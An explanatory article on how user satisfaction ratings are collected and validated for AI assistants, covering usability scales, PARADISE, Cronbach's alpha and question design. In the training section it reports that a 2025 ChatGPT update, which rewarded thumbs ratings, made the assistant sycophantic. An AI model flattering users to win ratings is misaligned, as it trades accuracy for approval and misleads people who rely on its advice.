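# User satisfaction ratings as a measure of AI assistants

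## What a satisfaction rating is and how it is collected

A satisfaction rating is a person's own report of how content they were with an answer, a conversation or a product. Such ratings are a common measure of the quality of AI assistants, which are language models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people talk to for help. Companies collect ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and pop-up surveys, or pay people to read conversations and score them. Academic researchers often use questionnaires. Developers use the scores to help decide which version of an assistant to release, and use some of them to train the next version.

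Anyone who reads a user satisfaction score has to ask what the ratings measure and why it is so often impossible to tell from the published account.

In an invented example, Nadia, a self-employed translator, is filling in a tax form and doesn't know how to enter a laptop she bought for work. She asks an assistant, which gives her a clear, friendly answer with a figure to copy. She types "great, thanks", clicks the thumbs-up under the answer and closes the window. A survey then asks how satisfied she was with the conversation, from 1 to 5, and she picks 4. A week later she reads the official guidance and finds that the figure was wrong, because she also uses the laptop privately, which reduces the amount she can claim. The assistant never asked about private use. Nadia gave both ratings honestly, but the company now has two favourable ratings of a bad answer.

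### Who rates, and what they rate

Nadia's rating is a user rating because she rated help she had asked for herself. The company could also have paid an annotator, someone who rates answers usually given to other people, to rate the same exchange. An annotator with tax training might have noticed the missing question about private use, but an untrained one would have missed it, as Nadia did.

*Rethinking the Human-Centered Evaluation of Conversational Systems* (Siro, 2025) describes a trade-off between collecting ratings from crowdworkers and collecting them from real users. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, have no real stake in the request, may judge superficially, and lose track of details as conversations get longer. Real users have a stake, but asking them for feedback in the middle of a task is intrusive and can spoil the experience they are rating. Crowdworkers'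 judgments can also depend heavily on what users say. When Siro had crowdworkers judge film recommendations, the instructions told them to decide whether a recommendation was relevant purely from the film-seeker's reply, so a reply of "great, thanks" would be enough to mark it as relevant.

Users can rate a single reply or a whole conversation, and the two ratings measure different things, even when the same person gives both. In Siro's study, crowdworkers rated 600 single replies and 200 whole conversations. Satisfaction with a single reply correlated most strongly with its relevance, at 0.61 (correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation). Satisfaction with a whole conversation correlated with whether it had aroused interest in a new film (0.62) and whether it had completed the task (0.60).

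People can also rate a whole product. In the survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), respondents gave the top three assistant platforms almost identical satisfaction scores, and paying for a subscription made no meaningful difference. These ratings presumably reflect months of use, habit and price, so a single error, such as a wrong tax figure, would hardly affect them.

These levels are not always kept separate in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks its users "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* page calls the resulting score "a simple product satisfaction metric". The question is about one session, but Anthropic treats the answer as a measure of the product, an inference that may well be reasonable when many answers are combined.

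### When, and in what format

Nadia clicked the thumb within seconds, answered the survey at the end, and was never asked again. She would probably have picked 1 if someone had asked her a week later. Siro notes that frequent questions annoy people, while late ones miss the details of the interaction. However, late questions allow time for consequences to appear. Yang, in *Evaluate Human-AI Interaction*, a Stanford lecture from autumn 2025, adds that short sessions are prone to novelty bias, where people rate a system highly because it seems fancier than the alternative. Studies that run for a week or more can check whether the enthusiasm lasts, but they cost more and are too slow for a team that wants to compare versions every few days.

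The format limits what a person can express. Thumbs up or down allows only two ratings. Stars allow degrees, though the difference between three and four is undefined. An agreement scale, often called a Likert scale, presents a statement such as "The assistant solved my problem" and asks how strongly the person agrees. A choice between two answers shows which one the person prefers but not how good either is, so an answer with a wrong tax figure can still win if the other is worse.

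People can be inconsistent when they rate on a scale with several points. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again a short time later. Ratings at the extremes change less than ratings in the middle, and there is some evidence that people are more consistent when they choose between two options than when they pick a number.

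Researchers then turn the answers into a figure. In *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, Sauro and Lewis (2009) pooled data from 90 software tests. They had to rescale every score as a share of its maximum, because a 4 is a good score on a five-point scale but only the midpoint of a seven-point scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a "net satisfaction score", which is the percentage of respondents who are extremely satisfied minus the percentage who are dissatisfied. This formula treats people who are satisfied, but not extremely satisfied, the same as people with no opinion. Gemini's score of −4.5% therefore means that more respondents were dissatisfied than extremely satisfied, not necessarily that most disliked the product.

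Thumbs, stars and survey answers are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose. Implicit feedback is behaviour that others interpret as a sign of satisfaction. Nadia's "great, thanks" is implicit because she was being polite to the assistant, not filling in a form. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on programmers' messages to a coding assistant, labels thanks or a smooth move to the next step as satisfied and "No, that's wrong" as unsatisfied. It labels a new error message pasted without comment as "cannot judge".

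Other behaviour is harder to interpret. *BoRP* (2026) points out that a session can be long because the user is absorbed or because they are confused. Figures on whether users return come too late to guide quick changes. If Nadia goes back to the assistant after a week to ask how to correct her tax form, a count of returning users would record that as a success.

### Construct, item, reliability, validity

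Researchers who study measurement call what a score is meant to capture its construct. Nadia's 4 is a score meant to capture the construct of satisfaction. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating AI systems is a problem of social science measurement, and they borrow a framework from political science. In this framework, a researcher starts with a loose concept ("users are satisfied"), narrows it to an explicit definition ("contentment with the help received in this conversation"), and then builds an instrument to produce the scores. The instrument includes the question, the scale and the rule for combining answers. The definition can then be debated separately from the instrument, and people without technical training can join the debate about the definition. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers neglect that debate in particular.

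An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire. Nadia's exit survey had a single item. Longer questionnaires, including the standard scales developed by usability researchers, measure the same construct with several items so that an unusual interpretation of one question affects the score less.

Reliability is consistency across items, raters, or occasions. Nadia's rating of 4 is reliable across occasions if she would have picked 4 again the next morning, and across raters if two annotators reading her conversation would both have given it a 4. Validity is how well the measure captures what its makers say it measures. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for validity, and a few are easy to check on the exit survey. The question should look sensible to an outsider (face validity). Its scores should correlate with other measures of satisfaction, such as the thumbs ratings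 (convergent validity), and should not merely track something else, such as a liking for friendly prose (discriminant validity). If the company wants to know which users will stay, the scores should predict that (predictive validity).

The validity of a satisfaction rating depends on what it is used to measure. Nadia's rating of 4 may be a valid measure of how she felt that evening, but it is useless as a measure of whether the tax advice was right.

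*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) reports a real case in which ratings were reliable but invalid for picking agents that get the job done. Three annotators independently read 150 conversations between customer-service agents built on language models and simulated customers, and rated them on a seven-point scale. Their agreement was good (0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A benchmark determined whether the agent had done what the customer wanted, relying mainly on automatic checks such as the state of the shop's or airline's database. Of the conversations that the annotators rated 5 or higher, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfied annotator was no sign that the agent had succeeded. The annotators were reading about simulated customers, so the result does not carry over directly to users with a problem of their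 own.

### Satisfaction in the usability standard

Satisfaction was part of software engineering long before language models. The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of its standard 9241, defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources they use, such as time, effort and money, relative to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet the user's needs and expectations.

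By these definitions, Nadia's conversation was efficient and satisfying but not effective. The standard also lists "harm from use" as an outcome separate from usability. This covers negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, so it would include a penalty from the tax office.

The three can differ because of how satisfaction is defined. The definition refers to expectations, so a person who expected little can be satisfied with little. It also refers to the user's responses, and users respond to what they notice. An error the user discovers a week later cannot lower a rating given on the first evening. Conversely, an assistant that correctly told Nadia she could claim only part of the price might have received a lower rating for it.

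*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) used raw data from 73 studies of interactive software and found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with effectiveness and efficiency. The correlation with effectiveness was 0.164, so differences in one account for less than 3% of the variation in the other. The correlation with efficiency was 0.196. Both relations were in the expected direction in more than 80% of the studies. Six studies also asked participants how well they thought they had done. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.22 with their actual performance, which was too variable to distinguish from zero. One reason satisfaction is only weakly related to performance therefore appears to be that people are poor judges of their own results.

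Sauro and Lewis's paper was a reply, and it reports higher correlations. When testers asked about satisfaction right after each task, the ratings correlated with task completion at 0.51. When they asked once, at the end of the whole test, the correlation was 0.24. Part of this gap comes from the averaging method. With the only method that suits both kinds of rating, the correlations are 0.42 and 0.24. The two questions also differ in subject as well as timing, since the one after a task is about the task and the one at the end is about the product. Still, asking about a specific task right after it seems to be the better guide to whether the task went well.

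Sauro and Lewis drew mostly on closed office tasks, such as submitting an expense report or installing paper in a printer, where the user can generally see whether it worked. Much of what people ask an assistant is more like Nadia's question, where a wrong answer looks the same as a right one. There is little reason to expect correlations as high as 0.5 for such requests.

### Satisfaction, perceived helpfulness, preference and trust

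Four constructs often travel under the name of satisfaction, and Nadia's evening separates them.

Satisfaction is how content Nadia was with the answer. Perceived helpfulness is her judgement of whether it moved her task forward. This may be closer to what a developer wants to know, but it is still a perception, and Nadia would have called the wrong figure helpful. Bodhwani and colleagues had their annotators rate perceived helpfulness separately, along with clarity, respect and willingness to return. None of these ratings had more than a very weak relation to whether the task had succeeded, so asking about helpfulness instead of satisfaction still did not measure task success well.

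Preference is comparative, so Nadia might prefer this assistant to another and be satisfied with neither. Hornbæk and Law found ten studies that measured both preference and some other form of satisfaction. The average correlation was 0.49, which is substantial but far too low to treat the two as interchangeable. People also don't always prefer the design they perform best with. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment on menus in which participants preferred the two-level design, although they worked much faster and made fewer errors with the one-level design.

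Trust is a willingness to rely on the assistant, especially without checking what it says, as Nadia did when she copied the figure onto the form. A person can trust an assistant without enjoying the conversation, or the reverse. High trust is good only if the assistant deserves it, which a trust rating can't establish.

### How ratings steer development

Developers mostly use ratings to compare versions. In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose half of the people with tax questions get the assistant Nadia used, and the other half get a version that first asks about private use. Because the groups are random, a clear difference in their ratings must come from the version. But the version with more thumbs-ups may not give better tax advice. The careful version could get lower ratings because its extra question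 takes time and users don't see the benefit that day.

Differences in satisfaction between versions of an assistant are often small. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested coding agents and found that swapping the underlying model changed user satisfaction by 5.86% in one comparison and 7.83% in another, while adding a planning step changed it by 3.1%. Users' ratings did not always match the agents' results on standard benchmarks.

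Human judgements can also be used in training. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use a large number of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a numerical score, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the common formulation, the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without a person judging each one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also be used. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that added them as a further reward signal. The update made the assistant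 more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes this to too much focus on "short-term feedback". If the people choosing between answers know only what Nadia knew on the first evening, the reward model learns to favour the confident wrong figure, because its training data doesn't include what she found out a week later.

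### What a published figure leaves open

Suppose a company announces that 90% of users are satisfied with its AI assistant's tax help. That could be a positivity rate, the share of thumbs-up among all thumbs clicked. If 1,000 people had a conversation, 40 clicked a thumb and 36 of those clicked up, the rate is 90%, though 960 people gave no rating. The figure could also be the share of survey respondents who picked 4 or 5, or it could come from annotators who had no tax form of their own to fill in. A reader can't tell from the figure alone which procedure produced it.

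Readers can tell how a rating was collected only if the procedure is described. Yang's lecture lists what a human evaluation should disclose: the type, scale and wording of the questions, their order and how many each person answered, the definitions of the criteria, and who the annotators were, including how the researchers recruited and paid them. All of this would fit on a page, yet Elangovan and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations in language research are repeatable. Incomplete reporting is also an old habit in neighbouring fields. Usability papers seldom reported how their measures correlated, so Hornbæk and Law had to write to authors for the raw data behind 386 papers, and only 92 authors sent any.

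## Questionnaires: standard scales and questions written for one study

Whoever designs a questionnaire has to choose the questions, turn each answer into a number and decide how much each number counts towards the score. In the 1990s, researchers at AT&T developed a framework for evaluating computers that people talked to, such as those that gave train times by phone. Researchers still use the framework's satisfaction survey, for example to test assistants for programmers.

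### PARADISE

Suppose two phone systems give out train times. One checks every detail with the caller and gets more callers the right train, but its conversations last about twice as long. To say which system is better, an evaluator has to know how much lost time a success is worth. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed taking the answer from users' satisfaction ratings. Their formula is:

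performance = α·N(κ) − (w₁·N(c₁) + w₂·N(c₂) + …)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, each c is a cost, α and the w's are weights, and N puts κ and the c's on a common scale.

To measure success, the evaluator gives callers a task with a known answer, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and compares the details exchanged in the call with an answer key. Kappa, which corrects the share of matches for chance, equals (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the share of details that match and E is the share expected to match by chance. If A is 79.5% and E is 7.9%, kappa is 0.777. Costs are things a good conversation has few of, such as utterances or "repairs" that correct a misunderstanding.

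N subtracts the average from each value and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. In the paper's example, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a call with 23 utterances scores −0.83. Without this step, the weights on the number of utterances and on kappa, which can't exceed 1, would not be comparable.

The evaluator then uses linear regression to find the weights that best predict the satisfaction ratings from success and costs. Walker and colleagues demonstrated this on 16 invented users with satisfaction ratings from 1 to 6. The resulting formula, 0.40·N(κ) − 0.78·N(repairs), accounted for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. It left out the number of utterances, partly because that was closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91). The quicker system scored higher (0.44 against −0.44) despite its lower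 average kappa (0.66 against 0.83), but the difference in scores fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The 92% isn't evidence about real callers, because the data were made up. But the example shows what can happen when satisfaction ratings determine the weights. If callers mind repairs more than wrong trains, a system that gives more wrong trains can score higher. Callers who don't yet know they have the wrong train can't mind it, just as Nadia couldn't mind her wrong tax figure on the first evening.

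The paper doesn't give the wording of a satisfaction survey. Litman and Pan, in *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, do. They had 20 AT&T summer employees phone a train-timetable system called TOOT, four times each. After each call the employees answered eight questions:

- Was the system easy to understand?
- Did it understand what they said?
- Was it easy to find the schedule they wanted?
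- Was the pace appropriate?
- Did they know what they could say at each point?
- How often was the system slow to reply?
- Did it work as they expected?
- Would they use it regularly?

Litman and Pan scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best, and added the scores to get "user satisfaction", which could range from 8 to 40. Satisfaction and task completion were both higher for the version of TOOT that let callers change how it ran the conversation. That version averaged 31.60 for satisfaction, compared with 26.68 for the fixed version, and its callers completed the task in 80% of calls, compared with 55%.

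However, none of the eight questions is about whether the caller was satisfied. Very different answers can also produce the same total. A caller who answers 3 to every question gets 24, and so does one who gives four 5s and four 1s. The survey also partly measures the factors that are supposed to explain its scores. When researchers find that accurate speech recognition predicts satisfaction, this is partly because one question is about whether the system understood the caller.

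Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, object to adding up answers in this way. They argue that a sum is meaningful only if there is evidence that all the questions measure the same construct, and that researchers using surveys like this one had not provided any. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, also found that subjective measures, including those used with PARADISE, were mostly improvised and rarely validated.

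Walker and colleagues warned against reusing a set of weights for other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes experiments in which researchers fitted the formula to 90% of the conversations and predicted satisfaction in the rest, or fitted it to one system and applied it to another. The predictions were much better for TOOT than for a system called ANNIE, and the method could not distinguish between different groups of users. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) nevertheless describes PARADISE as still widely used as a baseline.

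### Standard scales

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, consists of ten statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". The researcher subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the results and multiplies by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100.

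Suppose Nadia answers 4, 2, 5, 1, 4, 2, 4, 2, 3, 2. Her odd-numbered answers contribute 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15 points and her even-numbered ones 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16. The total is 31, so her score is 77.5. It makes sense only in comparison with other SUS scores, not as a percentage.

Brooke started with 50 statements and had 20 people rate two programs, one generally considered very easy to use and one considered almost impossible to use. He kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme answers. This is decent evidence that SUS scores can distinguish an easy program from a hard one. But none of the ten statements is about whether the system's answers are right, and a chat window with a single text box is easy to use even when the answers are wrong. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) used the 16-item Chatbot Usability Questionnaire instead, on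 the grounds that SUS doesn't cover conversational features such as how well the chatbot understands people and handles errors.

SASSI, Hone and Graham's questionnaire, is for systems that people speak to. These systems make speech recognition errors, which general software questionnaires don't cover. Earlier speech questionnaires could be insensitive. Hone and Graham cite an experiment with a large sample in which overall ratings did not differ between versions of an interface with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy.

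Hone and Graham gave 50 statements to users of four speech applications and got back 214 completed questionnaires. Exploratory factor analysis, which groups statements people tend to answer alike, produced six factors: accuracy, likeability, mental effort, annoyance, speed and "habitability", which is roughly whether users know what to say and what the system is doing. The resulting questionnaire has 34 items, according to Brunel University's *A Tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*. Hone and Graham called it a first step and said that its validity and sensitivity still had to be established. Fourteen years later, in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, Hone (2014) still called for a joint effort to validate it fully.

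BUS-11, the short form of the Bot Usability Scale, is a questionnaire for chatbots. Borsci, Schmettow and colleagues (2022), in *A confirmatory factorial analysis of the Chatbot Usability Scale*, started from a 15-item version that earlier work had cut from 42 items. They asked 209 people to look up specific information with five to ten customer-service chatbots each, from a pool of 26, and collected 1,292 questionnaires. They tested whether the answers grouped as the earlier work predicted, then dropped the four items that fitted their groups least well. The remaining 11 cover how easy the chatbot is to find, how clear it is, the quality of its information, privacy and waiting time. Scores correlated at 0.68 with those from UMUX-LITE, a two-item usability questionnaire.

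That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people filled in both questionnaires at the same time, so anything they had failed to notice would affect both. Nadia would have agreed with the item on accuracy, "I feel like the chatbot's responses were accurate". Of the four dropped statements, one said that the interaction felt like an ongoing conversation, and another said that the chatbot could cope when the line of conversation was unclear. These qualities may have mattered little for looking up a fact on a company's website, but they are much of what people now want from an assistant.

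Borsci and colleagues also point out that consistent answers may show only that some people are easier to please than others, which doesn't help anyone choose between chatbots. To test whether a scale separates chatbots, researchers have to average the answers for each chatbot and analyse those averages instead of individual people's answers. When Borsci and colleagues did this, their model of how the items group together fitted clearly worse. The result isn't conclusive because they had only 26 chatbots, but most validation studies never run the test.

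Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and Davis built the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) in 2003 from eight earlier models to predict whether people will use a technology. People answer questions about how useful they expect the technology to be, how easy it is to use, whether people who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the resources and support they need. They also say whether they intend to use it. In data from employees at four organisations introducing new software, the model explained about 70% of the variation in intention. However, intention is also a questionnaire answer, and a person may intend to keep using an assistant because their employer requires it.

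These scales become outdated quickly. In *Developing the SUISQ-RVI for streamlined usability assessment of modern speech interfaces*, Li, Tang and colleagues found in a pilot that the four-factor structure of an older 25-item speech questionnaire may not suit conversational AI. A 17-item version with five factors worked better. Researchers also don't agree on which scale to use. *ChatGPT and U(X)* (2025) found that the validated instruments used in studies of ChatGPT include SUS, UTAUT, two chatbot scales and several questionnaires about attitudes to robots.

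### Cronbach's alpha

The figure that papers usually report in support of a questionnaire is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability across items. It is high when people who score high on one item also tend to score high on the others. The formula is

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/T)

where k is the number of items, S is the sum of the variances of the individual items and T is the variance of the total score. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.)

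If a questionnaire has six items, each with a variance of 1, and the average correlation between them is 0.4, then the sum of the item variances, S, is 6. The variance of the total score, T, is 6 plus 0.4 for each of the 30 ordered pairs of different items, or 18. Alpha is therefore 6/5 × (1 − 6/18) = 0.8, which most researchers would call good.

When all items have the same variance, the formula for alpha simplifies to k·r/(1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. With an average correlation of 0.4, alpha is 0.57 for two items and 0.89 for twelve. A researcher can therefore raise alpha just by adding more questions of the same kind.

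A high alpha doesn't even show that the items measure a single thing. Suppose three of the six items are about friendliness and three are about accuracy, and each person gives the same answer to all three items on a topic. Suppose also that friendliness and accuracy are unrelated. Of the 15 pairs of items, 6 have a correlation of 1 and 9 have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.4 and alpha is 0.8, as before, even though the total score mixes two unrelated constructs.

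*Beyond Benchmarks* has a milder version of this. Its respondents rated the importance of nine possible reasons for using an assistant. For ChatGPT, the nine ratings had an alpha of 0.80 and an average correlation of 0.32, but they fell into two clusters, one about the product (quality, value, speed, interface, fit with work) and the other about word of mouth, discounts and content policy. A total of the nine would therefore be hard to interpret.

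A very high alpha can also be a warning. In *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), four items on students' intention to use chatbots had an alpha of 0.947, which implies an average correlation of about 0.82 between items by the simplified formula. The students were evidently answering much the same question four times, which makes the score more stable but adds little information.

Even if all the items measure one thing, it may be the wrong thing. People who received wrong figures, as Nadia did, might agree that the answer was accurate, clear and useful, while someone who distrusted the assistant might disagree with all three. These consistent answers would produce a high alpha regardless of the quality of the tax advice.

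### Questions written for one study

Researchers often shorten or adapt a standard scale, usually for sensible reasons. *Talk2X* (2025) took five questions from the Bot Usability Scale because the rest did not apply to its chatbot. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) left out BUS-11's accessibility and privacy items and added a seven-point question on satisfaction after each task. But the published reliability and validity figures are for the full scale, and nobody knows how far they hold for a selection of its items. *Mind the Style* (2026) kept all 19 items of a questionnaire on satisfaction with conversations for this reason. Even so, the study had to replace "the other person" with the chatbot's name, and the questionnaire was originally validated for conversations between people.

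*LLM-based Conversational AI Therapist for Daily Functioning Screening and Psychotherapeutic Intervention* (2024) departs much further from an existing scale. Its researchers took the 15-item Bot Usability Scale "into account" and wrote ten questions of their own, such as "Do you think the psychotherapies are helpful?" Average ratings on the last day of the two-week study ranged from 4.2 to 4.85 out of 5. There are no scores from other chatbots on the same ten questions, so readers can't judge by comparison how good these results are.

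Reusing questions doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, gave the PARADISE survey to 30 programmers who had spent up to 90 minutes working with what they thought was an AI assistant. People were actually typing the replies. On average, the programmers gave the assistant about 4 out of 5 for how well it understood them and how understandable it was, and about 2.8 for its pace and speed of reply. Individual programmers' averages across all the questions ranged from 1.5 to 4.9.

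That gap covers most of a five-point scale. Six people played the assistant and there were two sets of tasks, so some programmers may have got worse help. Others may be harsh raters who would have given low marks to anything. Each programmer rated only one session, so researchers can't separate the two explanations. If each had rated several assistants, researchers could at least have compared each rating with the same person's other ratings.

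Even the number of questions in the PARADISE survey varies between studies, so a reader who learns only that a study "used the PARADISE questions" doesn't know which questions the participants answered. Litman and Pan used eight, Hone and Graham list ten from a 1998 study, and Eberhart and colleagues mention nine, with the wording in an online appendix.

### Wording, format and order

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tested an assistant that offers help without being asked and adapts to its user. At the end, 34 participants answered five questions on five-point scales. One asked how the assistant's learning or changes had affected their "comfort, satisfaction, or willingness to use it again". Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it asks about more than one thing at once, and this one asks about three. A participant who felt more comfortable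 with the assistant but did not want to use it again could not answer accurately. The question also assumes that the assistant learned or changed, although it was set up not to do so for about a third of the participants.

A double-barrelled question hides any difference between people's opinions of its two halves. If Eberhart's programmers had been asked "Did the assistant understand you and reply quickly?", they would have had to merge a rating of about 4 with one of about 2.8. The therapy-chatbot study has a question of this kind, on whether the chatbot can "understand you and chat with you naturally". BUS-11 also has one, an item saying that the chatbot understands what the user wants and helps them achieve their goal. Validation doesn't reliably remove these questions, because factor analysis keeps items that people answer in line with the rest, and people often answer a vague, general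 question that way.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In an American experiment, Schuman and Presser (1981) asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% did. They gave another group the opposite statement, and about 57% agreed. Since majorities agreed with opposite statements, at least some of those people must have agreed because of the question's format.

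All of BUS-11's statements are favourable, so someone who answers 4 to everything gets a good score. On SUS, the same person gets 3 points for each favourable statement and 1 for each unfavourable one, which scales to 50 out of 100. Acquiescence also raises alpha when all the statements are worded in the same direction, because people who tend to agree will agree with all of them.

Unfavourable statements can lead to scoring errors, since the researcher has to reverse the answers before adding them up. *The Effect of Multiple Replies for Natural Language Generation Chatbots* (2022) does this by subtracting the answer from six, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Xuan and colleagues also reverse the answer on how intrusive the assistant felt. In their worked example, the five answers are 5, 2, 3, 2 and 4, which average 3.2, or 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example doesn't make clear whether the first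 2 is the raw answer about intrusiveness or the reversed one. If it is already reversed, 0.55 is right. If it is raw, it should have become a 4, and the score should have been 0.65.

The labels on a scale change the answers too. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked Germans to rate their success in life on an 11-point scale. When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value in the lower half (0 to 5). When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose an equivalent value (−5 to 0), apparently because people took negative numbers to mean failure and not just a lack of success.

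Studies of assistants often use answer labels carelessly. In the therapy-chatbot study, people answered "Are you willing to continue using CaiTI in the future?" on a scale from "poor" to "excellent". The 1998 survey that Hone and Graham describe had five possible answers for most questions and only yes, no or maybe for others, but put them all on the same scale from 1 to 5. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024), participants rated the length of a conversation from 1 (much too short) to 5 (much too long). This scale is reasonable, but its best answer is in the middle, so an average of 3 could mean that every conversation was the right length, or that half were far too short and half far too long.

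Question order matters because earlier questions bring things to mind. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) asked people how satisfied they were with their lives and with their marriages. The answers correlated at 0.32 when the life question came first and at 0.67 when the marriage question did. Similarly, a question about accuracy might make Nadia consider accuracy when she rates her overall satisfaction, while one about friendliness would remind her how pleasant the assistant was. Borsci and colleagues put their questions in a new random order each time, which keeps the influence from always running in the same direction, though one question can still affect the next.

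Many studies and most product surveys measure satisfaction with a single question. Hone and Graham advise against this because people interpret wording differently. Researchers also can't calculate alpha from a single question. Still, the loss can be modest. Wanous, Reichers and Hudy (1997) pooled 17 studies of job satisfaction and found that single questions correlated at 0.63 on average with longer scales. One clear question may be good enough for a simple judgement that people have already formed, and asking it right after the task is probably more useful than adding nine more questions at the end. A single question is a poor choice when the researcher wants to know why people were dissatisfied, or when the expected differences are small.

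### A survey across seven products

*Beyond Benchmarks* relies heavily on a single question, in which participants rated their satisfaction with each assistant they had used in the past six months, from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied). They also rated each assistant's performance on six kinds of task and rated nine reasons for using it. Awan, Munaf and Noor recruited people in late 2025 through Reddit communities and professional networks and received 388 responses, 180 of them complete. The comparisons between products use the 237 responses from the second of two waves.

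| Assistant | Ratings | Average satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The top three products are statistically tied. A test across all seven found a difference, mainly because of Llama's low ratings, but no single pair differed significantly after a correction for the 21 comparisons. The tie doesn't show that people like the products equally, because with 45 ratings for Claude and 139 for ChatGPT, the data are compatible with a real gap of about a third of a point in either direction.

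The averages also depend heavily on who is rating. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, and people who had started with another assistant gave it 2.82. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the difference between the best and worst products in the table. Starting with ChatGPT may not have caused it, since people who try one assistant after another may be harder to please. About 72% of ChatGPT's raters were in the first group. If half had been, with the same two averages, ChatGPT would have scored 3.49 and there would be no three-way tie.

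Overall satisfaction can also hide differences that matter to particular users. Claude averaged 4.00 on technical and analytical tasks and Gemini 3.19, a significant difference. Claude's lead over ChatGPT (3.65) was not significant.

The sample is far from typical of the people who use these products. Almost 80% used AI chat daily and 28% were software developers. Everyone chose to take part, and people who had given up on a product more than six months earlier did not rate it. Participants rated several assistants in a row, so their opinion of one may have affected their opinion of the next. The researchers also changed the questionnaire partway through, adding DeepSeek and Mistral to the list of products after many early participants had typed them in under "Other". They acknowledge these problems and add that a five-point scale may produce ties. If most people are fairly satisfied with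 whatever they use, they will pick 3, 4 or 5, and the averages will be close even if people have clear preferences. Asking participants which of two assistants they would rather keep might have revealed differences that the satisfaction question could not.

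## Ratings of how aware an assistant seems

In some questionnaires, users rate how aware the assistant seems rather than how satisfied they are. Perceived awareness includes at least three constructs: the judgement that the assistant understands the user's situation and needs, that it notices their emotions, and that it is conscious. A tax assistant could seem to understand exactly what someone needs without seeming to notice their mood, and few people would conclude from its competence that it feels anything.

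### Situation and needs

*Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)* (Schmidmaier et al., 2024) presents a ten-item questionnaire that includes "The system understood my goals", "The system understood my needs" and "The system understood my intentions". People rate their agreement with each item on a slider from 0 to 100. A high score on these three items means that they felt understood, but users can only judge an answer against the needs they know they have. Nadia would have given a high score because she wanted a figure and got it, even though the assistant never learned the most important fact about her situation, which was that she also used the laptop privately.

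These three items form a subscale with a fourth, "I trusted the system", because people tended to give similar answers to all four. A higher score on the subscale could therefore mean that users felt better understood or that they trusted the system more.

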